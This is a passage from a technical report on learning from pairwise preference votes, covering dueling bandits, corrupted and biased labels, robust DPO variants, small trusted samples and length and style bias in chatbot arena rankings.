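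A Condorcet winner doesn't always exist. Brost, Seldin and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Dueling Bandits and Their Application to Online Ranker Evaluation*, give the example of a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The search rankers they built from a Yandex dataset for their own experiments also had no Condorcet winner. For most tests, they used a subset of 200 rankers that did have one.

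*Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) instead defines the best option as the Borda winner, which has the highest average probability of beating the others. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. Their average win probabilities are 50% for A, 65% for B and 35% for C, so B is the Borda winner even though it usually loses to A.

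A Borda winner always exists, but finding it can take many comparisons. To estimate an option's average win rate against the others, the learner may have to keep showing options it already knows are poor. When preferences can change arbitrarily from round to round, Saha and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable regret over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt T$ for ordinary bandits, where the learner observes a reward for each option it picks. For a million rounds, these rates give 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

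The Bradley-Terry model rules out cyclic preferences because it gives each item a single score. Unlike a position effect, a length bias cannot be detected from a cycle of comparisons, so the absence of cyclic preferences is not evidence that raters are unbiased.

### How search engines compare rankings

Yisong Yue and colleagues introduced dueling bandits in 2009, and search engines were one of the first applications. An engineer with several ranking programs wants to know which one users prefer. Users rarely say, so the engineer infers their preferences from clicks. Brost and colleagues report that mixing two rankers' results into one list and counting clicks can require 10 to 100 times less data than measuring each ranker separately. Each mixed list is a duel, and the bandit algorithm chooses which two rankers to compare next.

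Clicks depend on position, because users look at the top of the page more than the bottom. A common mixing scheme, team-draft interleaving, tries to cancel this effect:

1. A coin toss decides which ranker goes first, and that ranker places its top document.
2. The other ranker places its highest document that isn't already on the list.
3. A new coin toss decides the order for the next two places, and so on until the list is full.
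4. Each click counts for the ranker that placed the document, and the ranker with more clicks wins.

If all documents are equally relevant, neither ranker has an advantage. But *Taking the Counterfactual Online* (Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) proves that the scheme can choose the wrong ranker when relevance varies.

Their example has one query and three documents. Ranker 1 orders them A, B, C, and ranker 2 orders them B, C, A. Users look at the first position 100% of the time, the second 90% and the third 80%. When they look at a document, they click A 10% of the time, B never and C always. Ranker 1's own list would get $1.0\times0.1+0.8\times1=0.90$ clicks per query. Ranker 2's would get $0.9\times1+0.8\times0.1=0.98$, so ranker 2 is better.

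In the mixed list, ranker 1 always places A and ranker 2 always places B, whichever goes first. C therefore always comes third, and a coin toss decides which ranker gets credit for it. Ranker 2's advantage was ranking C higher, but clicks on C now help both rankers equally on average, while clicks on A always help ranker 1. As a result, ranker 1 wins 41.9% of queries and ranker 2 wins 36.2%, with the rest tied, and running more queries only increases confidence in the wrong ranker.

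Oosterhuis and de Rijke constructed similar counterexamples for two other schemes, probabilistic and optimized interleaving. They also simulated 1,000 comparisons between rankers on two public datasets. Even after three million queries per comparison, the interleaving methods chose the wrong ranker at least 2.2% of the time, mostly when the rankers' click rates differed by less than 1%. The rate could differ for real users, because the simulation used a single model of how people click. Earlier studies with real users compared at most 38 ranking systems, too few to detect such a small error rate reliably.

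The paper's remedy is to weight each click according to how likely users were to look at that document. Let $\rho_d$ be the probability that a user looks at document $d$ in the lists shown, and let $\lambda_d$ be the probability under ranker 1's list minus the probability under ranker 2's. A click on $d$ then counts as $\lambda_d/\rho_d$. Suppose the engine shows the list A, B, C. A click on A counts as $(1.0-0.8)/1.0=0.2$, and a click on C counts as $(0.8-0.9)/0.8=-0.125$. Users click A 10% of the time and C 80% of the time, so the average is $0.02-0.10=-0.08$, which equals the true difference, $0.90-0.98$.

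The LogOpt algorithm also chooses which lists to show so that this estimate converges quickly. On one dataset, it needed about half as many queries as showing each ranker's list to a separate group of users. On the other, the advantage was less clear. The proof that the estimate is unbiased assumes that the viewing probabilities are correct. A search engine can learn these probabilities by swapping documents between positions.

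The method works for position bias because the search engine can change a document's position without changing the document. It doesn't correct for a misleading title that attracts clicks wherever it appears, because it treats the chance that a user clicks a document after looking at it as the document's relevance.

### Learning when some votes are false

Another line of research allows for an adversary, such as a company that pays for fake clicks, who reverses some results. The corruption budget $C$ is the total number of results the adversary can reverse. The learner doesn't know which results were reversed.

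*Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021) studies a fixed set of $K$ options with a Condorcet winner. In each round, chance determines a result for every pair, an adversary reverses some of these results, and the learner sees the result for the pair it picks. Many older algorithms discard an option after it loses often enough, so a few early reversals can make them discard the best option permanently. Agarwal and colleagues show that existing algorithms can have regret proportional to $T$ even when the number of reversals grows only as $\log T$.

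Their algorithm never discards an option. It keeps a current favourite and compares it with a randomly chosen challenger, picking challengers more often if they did well recently. A challenger replaces the favourite as soon as it has won most of their meetings. The algorithm works in increasingly long periods and estimates each option's gap only from the latest one, so early reversals stop affecting these estimates. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, its regret is at most

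$$\frac{K^2C}{\Delta_{\min}}+\sum_i\frac{K^2}{\Delta_i^2}+\sum_i\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i},$$

where the sums run over all options except the best and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest of their gaps. Only reversals in comparisons that involve the best option count toward $C$. The algorithm doesn't need to know $C$, and without corruption its regret grows only as $\log T$. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, later improved the bound, mainly by removing the factor $K^2/\Delta_{\min}$ from the corruption term.

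There are too many possible chatbot responses to estimate each one's reward separately. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) describes each response by $d$ features and assumes that its reward is a weighted sum of them. The adversary is stronger here because it sees the chosen pair and the honest vote before deciding whether to reverse the vote.

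Their algorithm gives less weight to votes on unfamiliar comparisons. Let $\phi_t$ be the difference between the two responses' features, and let the matrix $\Sigma_t$ summarize the comparisons so far. The learner's uncertainty about the new comparison is $\sqrt{\phi_t^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}\phi_t}$, which is small if it has already seen many similar ones. The weight of the vote is

$$w_t=\min\left\{1,\;\frac{\alpha}{\text{uncertainty}}\right\}.$$

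With $\alpha=0.1$, a vote with uncertainty 0.5 gets a weight of 0.2, and one with uncertainty 0.05 gets full weight. Each reversed vote can then add at most $\alpha$ to the algorithm's margin of error, so $C$ of them add at most $\alpha C$. Making $\alpha$ inversely proportional to $C$ keeps this total fixed. Apart from constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

$$\frac{d\sqrt T+dC}{\kappa}.$$

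Here $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward gaps into winning probabilities. For the logistic curve it is at most 1/4, and it is much smaller if some responses are far better than others. Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound for every such curve. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) also proves a lower bound in which the corruption term grows in proportion to $C$.

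To set $\alpha$, the developer has to guess how many reversals to allow for. If the true number is below the guess, the bound holds with the guess in place of $C$. If it is higher, the bound on regret is only proportional to $T$. With a guess of $\sqrt T$, regret grows no faster than it would without an adversary, provided there are fewer than $\sqrt T$ reversals. But $\sqrt T$ is only 1% of votes when $T$ is 10,000, and 0.1% when $T$ is a million.

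### Why the bounds don't cover a common bias

A bias that most raters share reverses a roughly constant share of votes, so $C$ grows in proportion to $T$. In the earlier example, suppose the short chicken answer is better by 0.4 in log-odds but raters add 0.6 for length. The short answer should win 59.9% of the time but wins only 45.0%. An adversary would have to reverse 14.9% of the votes on this pair to have the same effect. If only a tenth of all comparisons are like this one, $C$ is still about 15,000 in a million rounds, 15 times the safe guess. Any regret bound proportional to $C$ also grows in proportion to $T$, as does the regret of a learner that picks options at random. Saha and Gaillard likewise guarantee that regret grows more slowly than $T$ only if $C$ does.

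The weights don't help much either, because they depend on how unfamiliar a comparison is, not on which response won. As votes between long and short answers accumulate, the learner becomes more certain about such comparisons and gives the biased votes full weight.

The learner's regret may still look very low if the developer calculates it from the votes. Measured by the votes, the long answer is better by 0.2. The table gives the regret per round in log-odds, as the sum of the shortfalls of the two answers the learner shows.

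| Answers shown | Regret according to the votes | Regret according to true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Short and short | 0.4 | 0 |
| Short and long | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Long and long | 0 | 0.8 |

A successful learner soon shows the long answer in both positions of each comparison. After 10,000 such rounds, its regret is zero when measured by the votes and 8,000 when measured by true quality.

A better algorithm couldn't solve this with votes alone. The two columns also describe two worlds that produce identical votes. In the first, raters are fair and the long answer is better by 0.2. In the second, raters add 0.6 to the long answer, and the short answer is actually better by 0.4. Because the votes are identical, the learner behaves the same way in both worlds. If it fills two thirds of the slots with the short answer, its regret is about 0.27 per round in each world, and any other mix raises the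 regret in one of them. Every learner therefore has regret proportional to $T$ in at least one of the two worlds.

A dueling bandit can also make the bias harder to correct later. Once it settles on long answers, it rarely requests votes on short ones. A developer who then discovers the bias has little data on the answers that the learner wrongly rejected.

### Bias from late results

*Biased Dueling Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (Yi, Kang and Li, 2024) studies results that arrive late, and uses "biased" in a different sense from this report. Until a result arrives, the learner records a loss for the first option in the pair. For example, a shop suggests product B to someone who is looking at product A. Until the customer switches to B, the shop's data suggest that the customer prefers A.

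Suppose the first option wins 60% of the time, but only 35% of results arrive within an hour. After an hour, the learner has recorded wins in 21% of rounds. Dividing by 0.35 recovers the true rate of 60%. The first of the two algorithms makes this kind of correction, which requires the developer to know how the delays are distributed, while the second requires only the average delay.

The paper compares the effect to a location effect, but its model contains no preference for a location or for any attribute of the options. Unlike a rater's preference for length, the bias would disappear if every result arrived immediately.

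### Choosing pairs for preference data

Some preference-training methods also choose comparisons as votes come in. In *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025) choose the prompts a neural network is most uncertain about. They then compare the network's highest-rated response with another that is promising but different. They prove that the resulting policy improves as votes accumulate if the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model. The proof therefore allows for random noise but not for a bias toward longer responses, and their experiments used synthetic preferences.

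A larger test shows that the standard dueling-bandit rules can be a poor choice for fine-tuning. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models answer each prompt. A group of small networks predicted each answer's reward and the uncertainty of that prediction, and a selection rule used these predictions to pick two answers. An AI judge scored both, and the higher-scoring one won. The researchers then trained a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model on the selected pairs, both starting from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points.

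| Rule for choosing pairs | DPO policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax: the most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling: two likely winners | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB: a strong answer and its toughest rival | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS: a likely winner and a likely loser | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB: the largest plausible quality gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |

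The three middle rules come from research on dueling bandits, and all of them did worse than random selection for DPO. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found good answers, as low regret requires, but they often compared two strong answers, which gives DPO little contrast to learn from. DRTS and DeltaUCB, which Melikidze and colleagues designed to find large gaps between answers, did much better. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these two rules outperformed policies trained on 60,000 random pairs.

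Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from active selection. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the model being trained writes the answers. Their rule chose prompts where the model was uncertain, then the answer pairs with the largest gap between DPO scores. Models trained this way won no more often than models trained on random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Active selection did help one model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs.

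Both experiments favoured large predicted gaps, so their results may differ because of the answers each had available. Melikidze and colleagues could choose among answers from 30 models of very different quality, while Oh and colleagues had only one policy's answers to each prompt. Active selection may therefore be most useful when the candidates vary widely.

Neither experiment tested biased human raters, because AI judges or reward models supplied the labels. Choosing the pairs with the largest predicted gaps could make a bias worse. If the reward model has already learned to prefer long answers, those pairs will tend to differ in length, and biased raters will confirm its predictions. Melikidze and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify the biases of annotators or judges.

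None of the rules in these experiments is designed to separate an attribute from quality, but a developer could choose pairs for that purpose. Suppose longer answers are usually more accurate, and the differences in length and accuracy have a correlation of 0.9 across pairs. When votes are close to even, estimating the separate effects of length and accuracy then takes about $1/(1-0.9^2)\approx5.3$ times as many votes as with no correlation. The learner could reduce the correlation by requesting more pairs in which the longer answer is less accurate. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses edited pairs for a similar purpose, although they were created in advance instead of being chosen as votes arrived.

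Such a rule would need a measure of accuracy that doesn't come from the same biased votes. It also wouldn't identify the shared bias, so the learner would still need outside information, such as votes from trusted raters. The learner could, however, choose which pairs to send to them.

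## Robust statistics and small trusted samples

Robust statistics works well when most votes are sound and only a few raters are careless or hostile. When most raters share a bias, sound votes may be the minority, and the developer needs a separate source of trusted votes.

### Huber's contamination model

The statistician Peter Huber proposed the standard model of bad data in 1964. Each observation comes from the assumed distribution $P$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and from some other distribution $Q$ with probability $\varepsilon$:

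$$(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q.$$

$Q$ can be anything, including the worst possible choice for the estimate at hand.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 10% and response A wins exactly half of a very large number of votes. The sound raters may prefer A 55.6% of the time while the other raters always reject it, since $0.9\times0.556=0.5$. Or the sound raters may prefer A only 44.4% of the time while the others always choose it. The true quality gap could be anywhere from $-0.22$ to $0.22$ in log-odds. Collecting more votes would make the 50% estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow this range.

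In the chicken example, the short answer is better by 0.4, and fair raters choose it 59.9% of the time. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of raters always choose the longer answer, the short one wins $(1-\varepsilon)\times59.9\%$ of the time, so it loses its majority once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 16.5%. At 20%, it wins 47.9% of the time. Suppose a model initially gives each answer half the time. Training it on the votes from the 20% case, with a penalty strength of 0.1, would lower the short answer's share to 30%, whereas training on fair votes would raise it to 98%.

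Robust methods are most useful for measurements that can take extreme values. If someone records a height of 1.7 metres as 17, the mean of a small sample changes a lot and the median hardly at all. A vote has only two possible values, so a wrong one looks like any other. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) calculate that even someone who knew the true quality gap $d$, and that half of all votes had been reversed, would misjudge whether a given vote had been reversed with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. That is 40% for a gap of 0.4 and 2% for a gap of 4. A robust method can therefore recognise bad votes only when they contradict a clear pattern in the others.

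### Correcting for a known flip rate

Three methods from 2024 apply these ideas to preference data, each with a different assumption about the bad votes. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label flips with the same known probability $\varepsilon$, which is below one half. Let $\ell(A,B)$ be the DPO loss when the data list A as the winner. Robust DPO replaces it with

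$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(A,B)-\varepsilon\,\ell(B,A)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose A is the true winner, so the data list A first with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and B first with probability $\varepsilon$. Averaged over these two cases, the coefficient of $\ell(A,B)$ is $[(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2]/(1-2\varepsilon)=1$, and the two contributions to the coefficient of $\ell(B,A)$ cancel. The noisy labels therefore give the same loss on average as clean labels would. However, the estimate is noisier and needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many votes to reach the same accuracy, which is 2.8 times as many with 20% flips and 25 times as many with 40%.

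Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews after flipping 40% of the labels at random. A sentiment classifier gave the model's reviews an average reward of 0.99, the same as for a model trained with DPO on clean labels. A model trained with ordinary DPO on the flipped labels scored 0.88.

### An outlier term for every vote

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume that bad labels are rare, though they may be arbitrary. Their method, R3M, gives vote $i$ its own adjustment $\delta_i$ and minimises the average of

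$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)+\delta_i\big)+\lambda|\delta_i|.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ keeps most adjustments at zero. With the reward model held fixed, the best adjustment is

$$\delta_i=\max\left\{0,\;\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}-\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\right\}.$$

Suppose $\lambda=0.7$ and the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points below the rejected one. The adjustment is then 1.15, and the vote's weight in training falls from 0.88 to 0.70. R3M in effect caps every vote's weight at $\lambda$, so a very surprising vote still trains the model to favor the chosen response, but less strongly. BA-DPO's bias term appears in the same place in the formula, but it belongs to a named attribute and applies to many votes at once, while R3M's adjustment depends only on how surprising the vote is.

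Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the reward is at most a constant times

$$\frac{4s}{n}+\frac{C\,m}{n},$$

where $s$ of the $n$ votes are bad, $m$ is the number of rewards to estimate and $C$ is another constant. The second term vanishes as votes accumulate. The first is proportional to the share of bad votes, so it vanishes only if that share does. If a fifth of all votes are bad in every batch, the guarantee never promises an accurate reward.

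In experiments with Llama 2 7B on existing human comparisons, a Claude 3 judge chose R3M's answers over the starting model's 64.1% of the time for dialogue and 62.1% for summaries. It chose DPO's answers over the starting model's 59.9% and 57.7% of the time. R3M adjusted 1.2% of the dialogue votes and 10.8% of the summary votes, and these matched Claude 3's choices less often than the other votes did.

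One of their tests did involve a systematic bias, in which simulated raters comparing clips of robots gave more weight to the end of each clip. When this bias was strongest, a running robot trained with R3M earned 79% of the reward it could earn when trained with the true reward, compared with 69% for the standard loss. The results varied considerably between runs, and the researchers chose each method's settings using true performance, which a developer with biased votes can't do. Still, R3M seems able to reduce some systematic errors.

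### Dropping the votes that fit worst

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, a paper first released in 2024, allow an attacker to inspect the data and then change up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it. This is a harsher version of Huber's model, since the attacker can choose which comparisons to change and can alter the responses' features as well as the votes. The method fits the reward to whichever $(1-\varepsilon)N$ of the $N$ comparisons it can explain best:

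$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\;\max_{|S|=(1-\varepsilon)N}\;\sum_{i\in S}\log P_\theta(\text{vote }i).$$

Checking every subset would take too long, so the algorithm alternates between fitting a reward and dropping the fraction $\varepsilon$ of comparisons with the lowest probability under that reward. It stops when the improvement becomes very small. Before the first fit, it filters the features for signs of tampering. After the last, it passes the reward to a policy-learning algorithm that also tolerates corrupted data.

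As Huber's model implies, the guarantees allow for some error that more data cannot remove. If the data cover all relevant behaviour evenly, the policy's shortfall is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$. If coverage is weaker, the bound on the shortfall grows with $\sqrt\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. With 1% corruption, $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ is about 0.32, before multiplying by factors for the length of the task and the number of features. The guarantees also require the rewards to be a weighted sum of known features, which is a strong assumption for chatbot answers.

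### Later tests

Luo and colleagues compared these approaches in simulations where they knew the true reward. They flipped between 10% and 40% of labels, either at random or according to a feature unrelated to the true preference. Their own method, RW-DPO, gives every label a reliability weight, so the fit can ignore or even reverse labels that it strongly contradicts. In the table, the relative error covers the whole reward, including its scale, and the angle measures only the error in its direction.

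| Method | Relative error, random flips | Relative error, feature-based flips | Angle in radians, feature-based flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, correct labels | 0.162 | 0.167 | 0.153 |
| DPO | 0.632 | 0.666 | 0.591 |
| Robust DPO | 0.406 | 0.556 | 0.592 |
| Trimmed fit, as in Mandal and colleagues | 0.410 | 0.560 | 0.576 |
| Outlier terms, as in R3M | 0.393 | 0.545 | 0.580 |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.526 | 0.566 |

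All the robust methods reduced the relative error, but with feature-based flips they hardly improved the reward's direction. The angle stayed at 32 to 34 degrees, compared with 9 degrees for correct labels. A developer can change the penalty strength to compensate for a reward of the wrong scale, but not for one with the wrong direction, which favours the wrong attributes. The comparison was also generous, because the researchers tuned every method on clean votes.

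In *DeDPO*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. A quarter of the training labels came from people. The rest came either from an AI judge that agreed with people about 80% of the time or from human labels with 20% flipped at random. The two sources had about the same error rate, but the AI judge's mistakes followed patterns. The scores below come from PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer.

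| Source of the other labels | DPO | Dr. DPO | Label smoothing | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 21.71 | 21.63 | 21.64 | 21.52 |
| Random flips | 21.49 | 21.66 | 21.62 | 21.51 |

All three alternatives to DPO beat it when the errors were random and did worse than DPO when the errors were systematic. The differences are small, but they agree with Cho and colleagues' experiment, in which Dr. DPO fell behind DPO once length determined which labels were flipped.

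*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also tested label flips that depended on the example. Robust DPO and ROPO lost less accuracy than DPO, but a method that predicted each label's chance of flipping from features such as length did better than both. That method, like BA-DPO, depends on someone choosing the right features.

Newer methods outperform robust DPO even on random flips. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on UltraFeedback with 30% of the labels flipped. A reward model scored RW-DPO's outputs higher than those of DPO trained on clean labels 55% of the time, compared with 40% for robust DPO, even though robust DPO was given the true flip rate. But RW-DPO identified only about 30% of the flipped labels, and Luo and colleagues didn't test feature-based flips on a language model.

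### Why robust fits fail on a shared bias

A mild preference for length breaks all three assumptions. It pushes votes toward longer answers, so the errors aren't random flips. It affects every vote on answers of different lengths, so the errors aren't sparse. And each rater's choice reflects both quality and length, so there is no separate group of bad votes for an algorithm to remove.

Suppose there are 10,000 votes on pairs like the chicken answers. The short answer is better by 0.4 in log-odds, but every rater adds 0.6 for length, so the long answer wins by 5,500 votes to 4,500. Votes for the short answer are less likely under any fit that puts the long answer ahead, so a trimmed fit that drops 10% of the data drops 1,000 votes for the better answer. This raises the long answer's share from 55% to 61%. The table gives the long answer's lead under each method, in log-odds. The true lead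 is $-0.40$.

| Method | Setting | Estimated lead of the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | 0.20 |
| Robust DPO | 10% flips | 0.25 |
| R3M | $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.37 |
| Trimmed fit | Drops 10% | 0.45 |

Every correction moves the estimate away from the truth. With a penalty strength of 0.1, DPO would raise the probability of the long answer from 50% to 88%, and the trimmed fit would raise it to 99%. Trimming would exaggerate a correct majority too.

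Real data contain many kinds of pairs, and a network could in principle learn from other kinds that the short answer is better. But if raters reward length everywhere, the network learns to reward it too. Luo and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the flipped votes are exactly those where the true reward and some wrong reward disagree. The wrong reward then explains all the clear votes, ordinary training moves toward it, and RW-DPO stays near it. Their proof allows a fixed share of flipped votes, but only if the initial fit already points in the right direction.

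### Correcting many votes with a few trusted ones

A developer can't identify a shared bias from votes alone, so the remaining option is to collect some votes from people or checks the developer trusts. Training only on these would waste the rest of the data. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both the trusted votes and the rest.

Suppose ordinary raters have voted on $N=10{,}000$ pairs and choose the short answer 45% of the time. Trusted raters judge a further random sample of $n=400$ pairs and choose the short answer 60% of the time. The ordinary raters also judge those 400 pairs, and choose the short answer 46% of the time. The estimate is

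$$\bar t_n+\lambda\,(\bar v_N-\bar v_n),$$

where $\bar t_n$ is the trusted average, and $\bar v_N$ and $\bar v_n$ are the ordinary raters' averages on the large and small samples. With $\lambda=1$ this gives $60\%+(45\%-46\%)=59\%$. The two ordinary averages estimate the same number, so their difference is zero on average, however biased the raters are. It serves only to correct for luck in the choice of the 400 pairs.

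The benefit depends on how closely the two kinds of votes agree. If their correlation is $\rho$ and ordinary votes are very plentiful, the best $\lambda$ multiplies the variance of the trusted average by $1-\rho^2$. For votes that split about evenly, 90% agreement means a correlation of 0.8, which reduces the variance as much as having 2.8 times as many trusted votes. But the raters in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. At that level, the correlation is about 0.45, and the reduction is equivalent to having only 26% more trusted votes.

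The same correction works for training if losses replace the averages:

$$L_n(\theta)+\lambda\big(L^{f}_N(\theta)-L^{f}_n(\theta)\big).$$

Here $L_n$ is the loss on trusted labels, and $L^f_N$ and $L^f_n$ are the losses on biased labels for the large and small samples. DeDPO uses this formula with $\lambda=N/(N+n)$. It reached a PickScore of 21.91 with 1,250 human labels and 3,750 from the AI judge, compared with 21.88 for DPO on 5,000 human labels. Ordinary DPO scored 21.76 on the 1,250 human labels alone and 21.71 after adding the uncorrected AI labels. On a second dataset, DeDPO's PickScore was slightly lower than that of DPO with uncorrected AI labels added (21.66 against 21.69).

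### ABC-Align

An unbiased correction can still be very noisy when there are few trusted labels. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that its variance can't fall below $S/n$, however many biased labels the developer adds. $S$ is the part of the trusted labels' variance that the biased labels can't predict. Their method accepts some bias in return for less noise. At each training step it combines three gradients, which are the directions in which different labels would change the model:

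$$a\,g^{\text{trusted}}_n+(1-a-b)\,g^{\text{biased}}_n+b\,g^{\text{biased}}_N.$$

On average, this equals $a$ times the trusted gradient plus $1-a$ times the biased one. So $a$ determines how much of the bias remains, and $b$ affects only the noise. With plentiful biased labels, the value of $a$ that minimises the expected squared error is

$$a=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n},$$

where $B$ is the size of the bias in the gradient. ABC-Align can't observe these quantities directly, so it adjusts $a$ and $b$ during training. To do this it splits each trusted batch in half and compares the gradients from the two halves.

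Frankel and colleagues trained the last layer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model on Skywork, a public set of comparisons. They kept 1% of the original labels as the trusted sample and randomly flipped 20% of the others. ABC-Align then predicted 77% of held-out labels correctly, compared with 70% for PP-SSL, an earlier method that keeps $a=1$, and 64% for training on the trusted labels alone. They also trained a whole model with DPO on UltraFeedback, with 5% trusted labels and 10% of the others flipped. There, ABC-Align reached 72%, PP-SSL 69%, and training on the trusted labels alone 64%.

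One experiment replaced the random flips with the judgments of weaker reward models, whose errors depended on features such as verbosity and formatting. With 5% trusted labels, the accuracies were:

| Source of biased labels | Agreement with dataset | Trusted only | Pooled without correction | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
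| GPT-2 Large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling the labels without correction was worse than discarding the biased ones when agreement was 66% or lower. ABC-Align did best in every row. In the last row, adding labels that agree with the dataset no more often than chance raised its accuracy by five points, even though the model shouldn't be able to learn from them which response is better. Some of ABC-Align's advantage may therefore come from another effect, such as reduced overfitting.

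Keeping some bias is a drawback if the bias is small and shared. If the trusted sample is so small that $S/n$ is four times $B^2$, the best $a$ is 0.2, and 80% of the bias stays in the gradient. This is sensible for reducing the squared error of each step, but policy training can turn a small bias in the reward into a large change in behaviour. Frankel and colleagues describe a variant that gradually removes the remaining bias but needs some extra memory.

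### The cost of trust

ABC-Align needs little extra computation when trusted labels are scarce, because each step processes $N+2n$ examples instead of $N+n$. The main expense is collecting the trusted labels, and a weaker penalty requires more of them. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the reward for one attribute accurately enough that, after training with $\beta=0.1$, a rate that should be 50% is typically off by no more than 5 points. The reward estimate must then be accurate to about 0.02, which takes about 10,000 trusted votes on pairs that differ only in that attribute. With $\beta=1$, the same accuracy in the rate would take about 100 votes.

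The correction also moves the model toward whatever the trusted raters prefer. If ordinary raters add 0.6 for length and trusted raters add 0.3, the corrected reward still adds 0.3 for length. Frankel and colleagues treated the dataset's original labels as trusted, but in UltraFeedback those labels came from GPT-4 rather than people. They also measured accuracy against held-out labels from the same source, so reproducing a bias in the original labels would have counted as accuracy.

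Experts with more time or better instructions may be less swayed by length, but they may also have different tastes from the people who will use the chatbot. Checking answers for correctness avoids this problem but can violate the correction's assumption that the trusted pairs are a random sample of all pairs. If a developer can check only mathematics and code, the bias measured there may be quite different from the bias in votes on letters or medical advice.

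## Length and style preferences

Few developers can afford to collect thousands of trusted votes for every attribute that might sway raters. Length and formatting are easier to correct for because a computer can measure them in every response, and researchers have built methods specifically for them. Even with these methods, votes alone aren't enough to determine how much of a preference for length is a mistake.

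### How much people favour long and formatted answers

The preference for longer answers varies by dataset. In MultiPref, clearly longer answers won 73% of votes. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park et al., 2024) found much smaller differences in two older datasets. Chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's public dialogue comparisons, and the averages were 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of Reddit summaries. On formatting, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports that when only one response used a list, people chose that response 65.5% of the time.

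None of these figures isolates the effect of a single attribute. Long answers, for example, may come from stronger models, and they tend to contain more headings and bold text. Chatbot arenas collect enough votes to separate some of these influences statistically.

### Style adjustment in chatbot arenas

A chatbot arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The operator then ranks the models with a Bradley-Terry model in which each chatbot has one score. To adjust for style, the operator adds a term for each measured feature:

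$$\log\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})}=s_A-s_B+\sum_f\gamma_f\,x_f.$$

Here $x_f$ is the amount of feature $f$ in A's answer minus the amount in B's, in standard deviations, and $\gamma_f$ is the change in log-odds per standard deviation. The adjusted ranking uses only the scores $s$, so it estimates how the models would compare if their answers matched in style. Chatbot Arena introduced this kind of adjustment in 2024.

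An arena gives each chatbot one score, and the chatbot's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt, so the regression can estimate $\gamma$ for length. It could not do this if every response had its own score, because those scores would absorb the effect of length. The estimate still combines the real value of length with any bias toward it.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied the method to Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They used about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models and measured only the text that was visible when each person voted. The table shows how much the odds of winning rose with each standard deviation increase in a feature. The last column uses slightly fewer votes because some measurements were missing.

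| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

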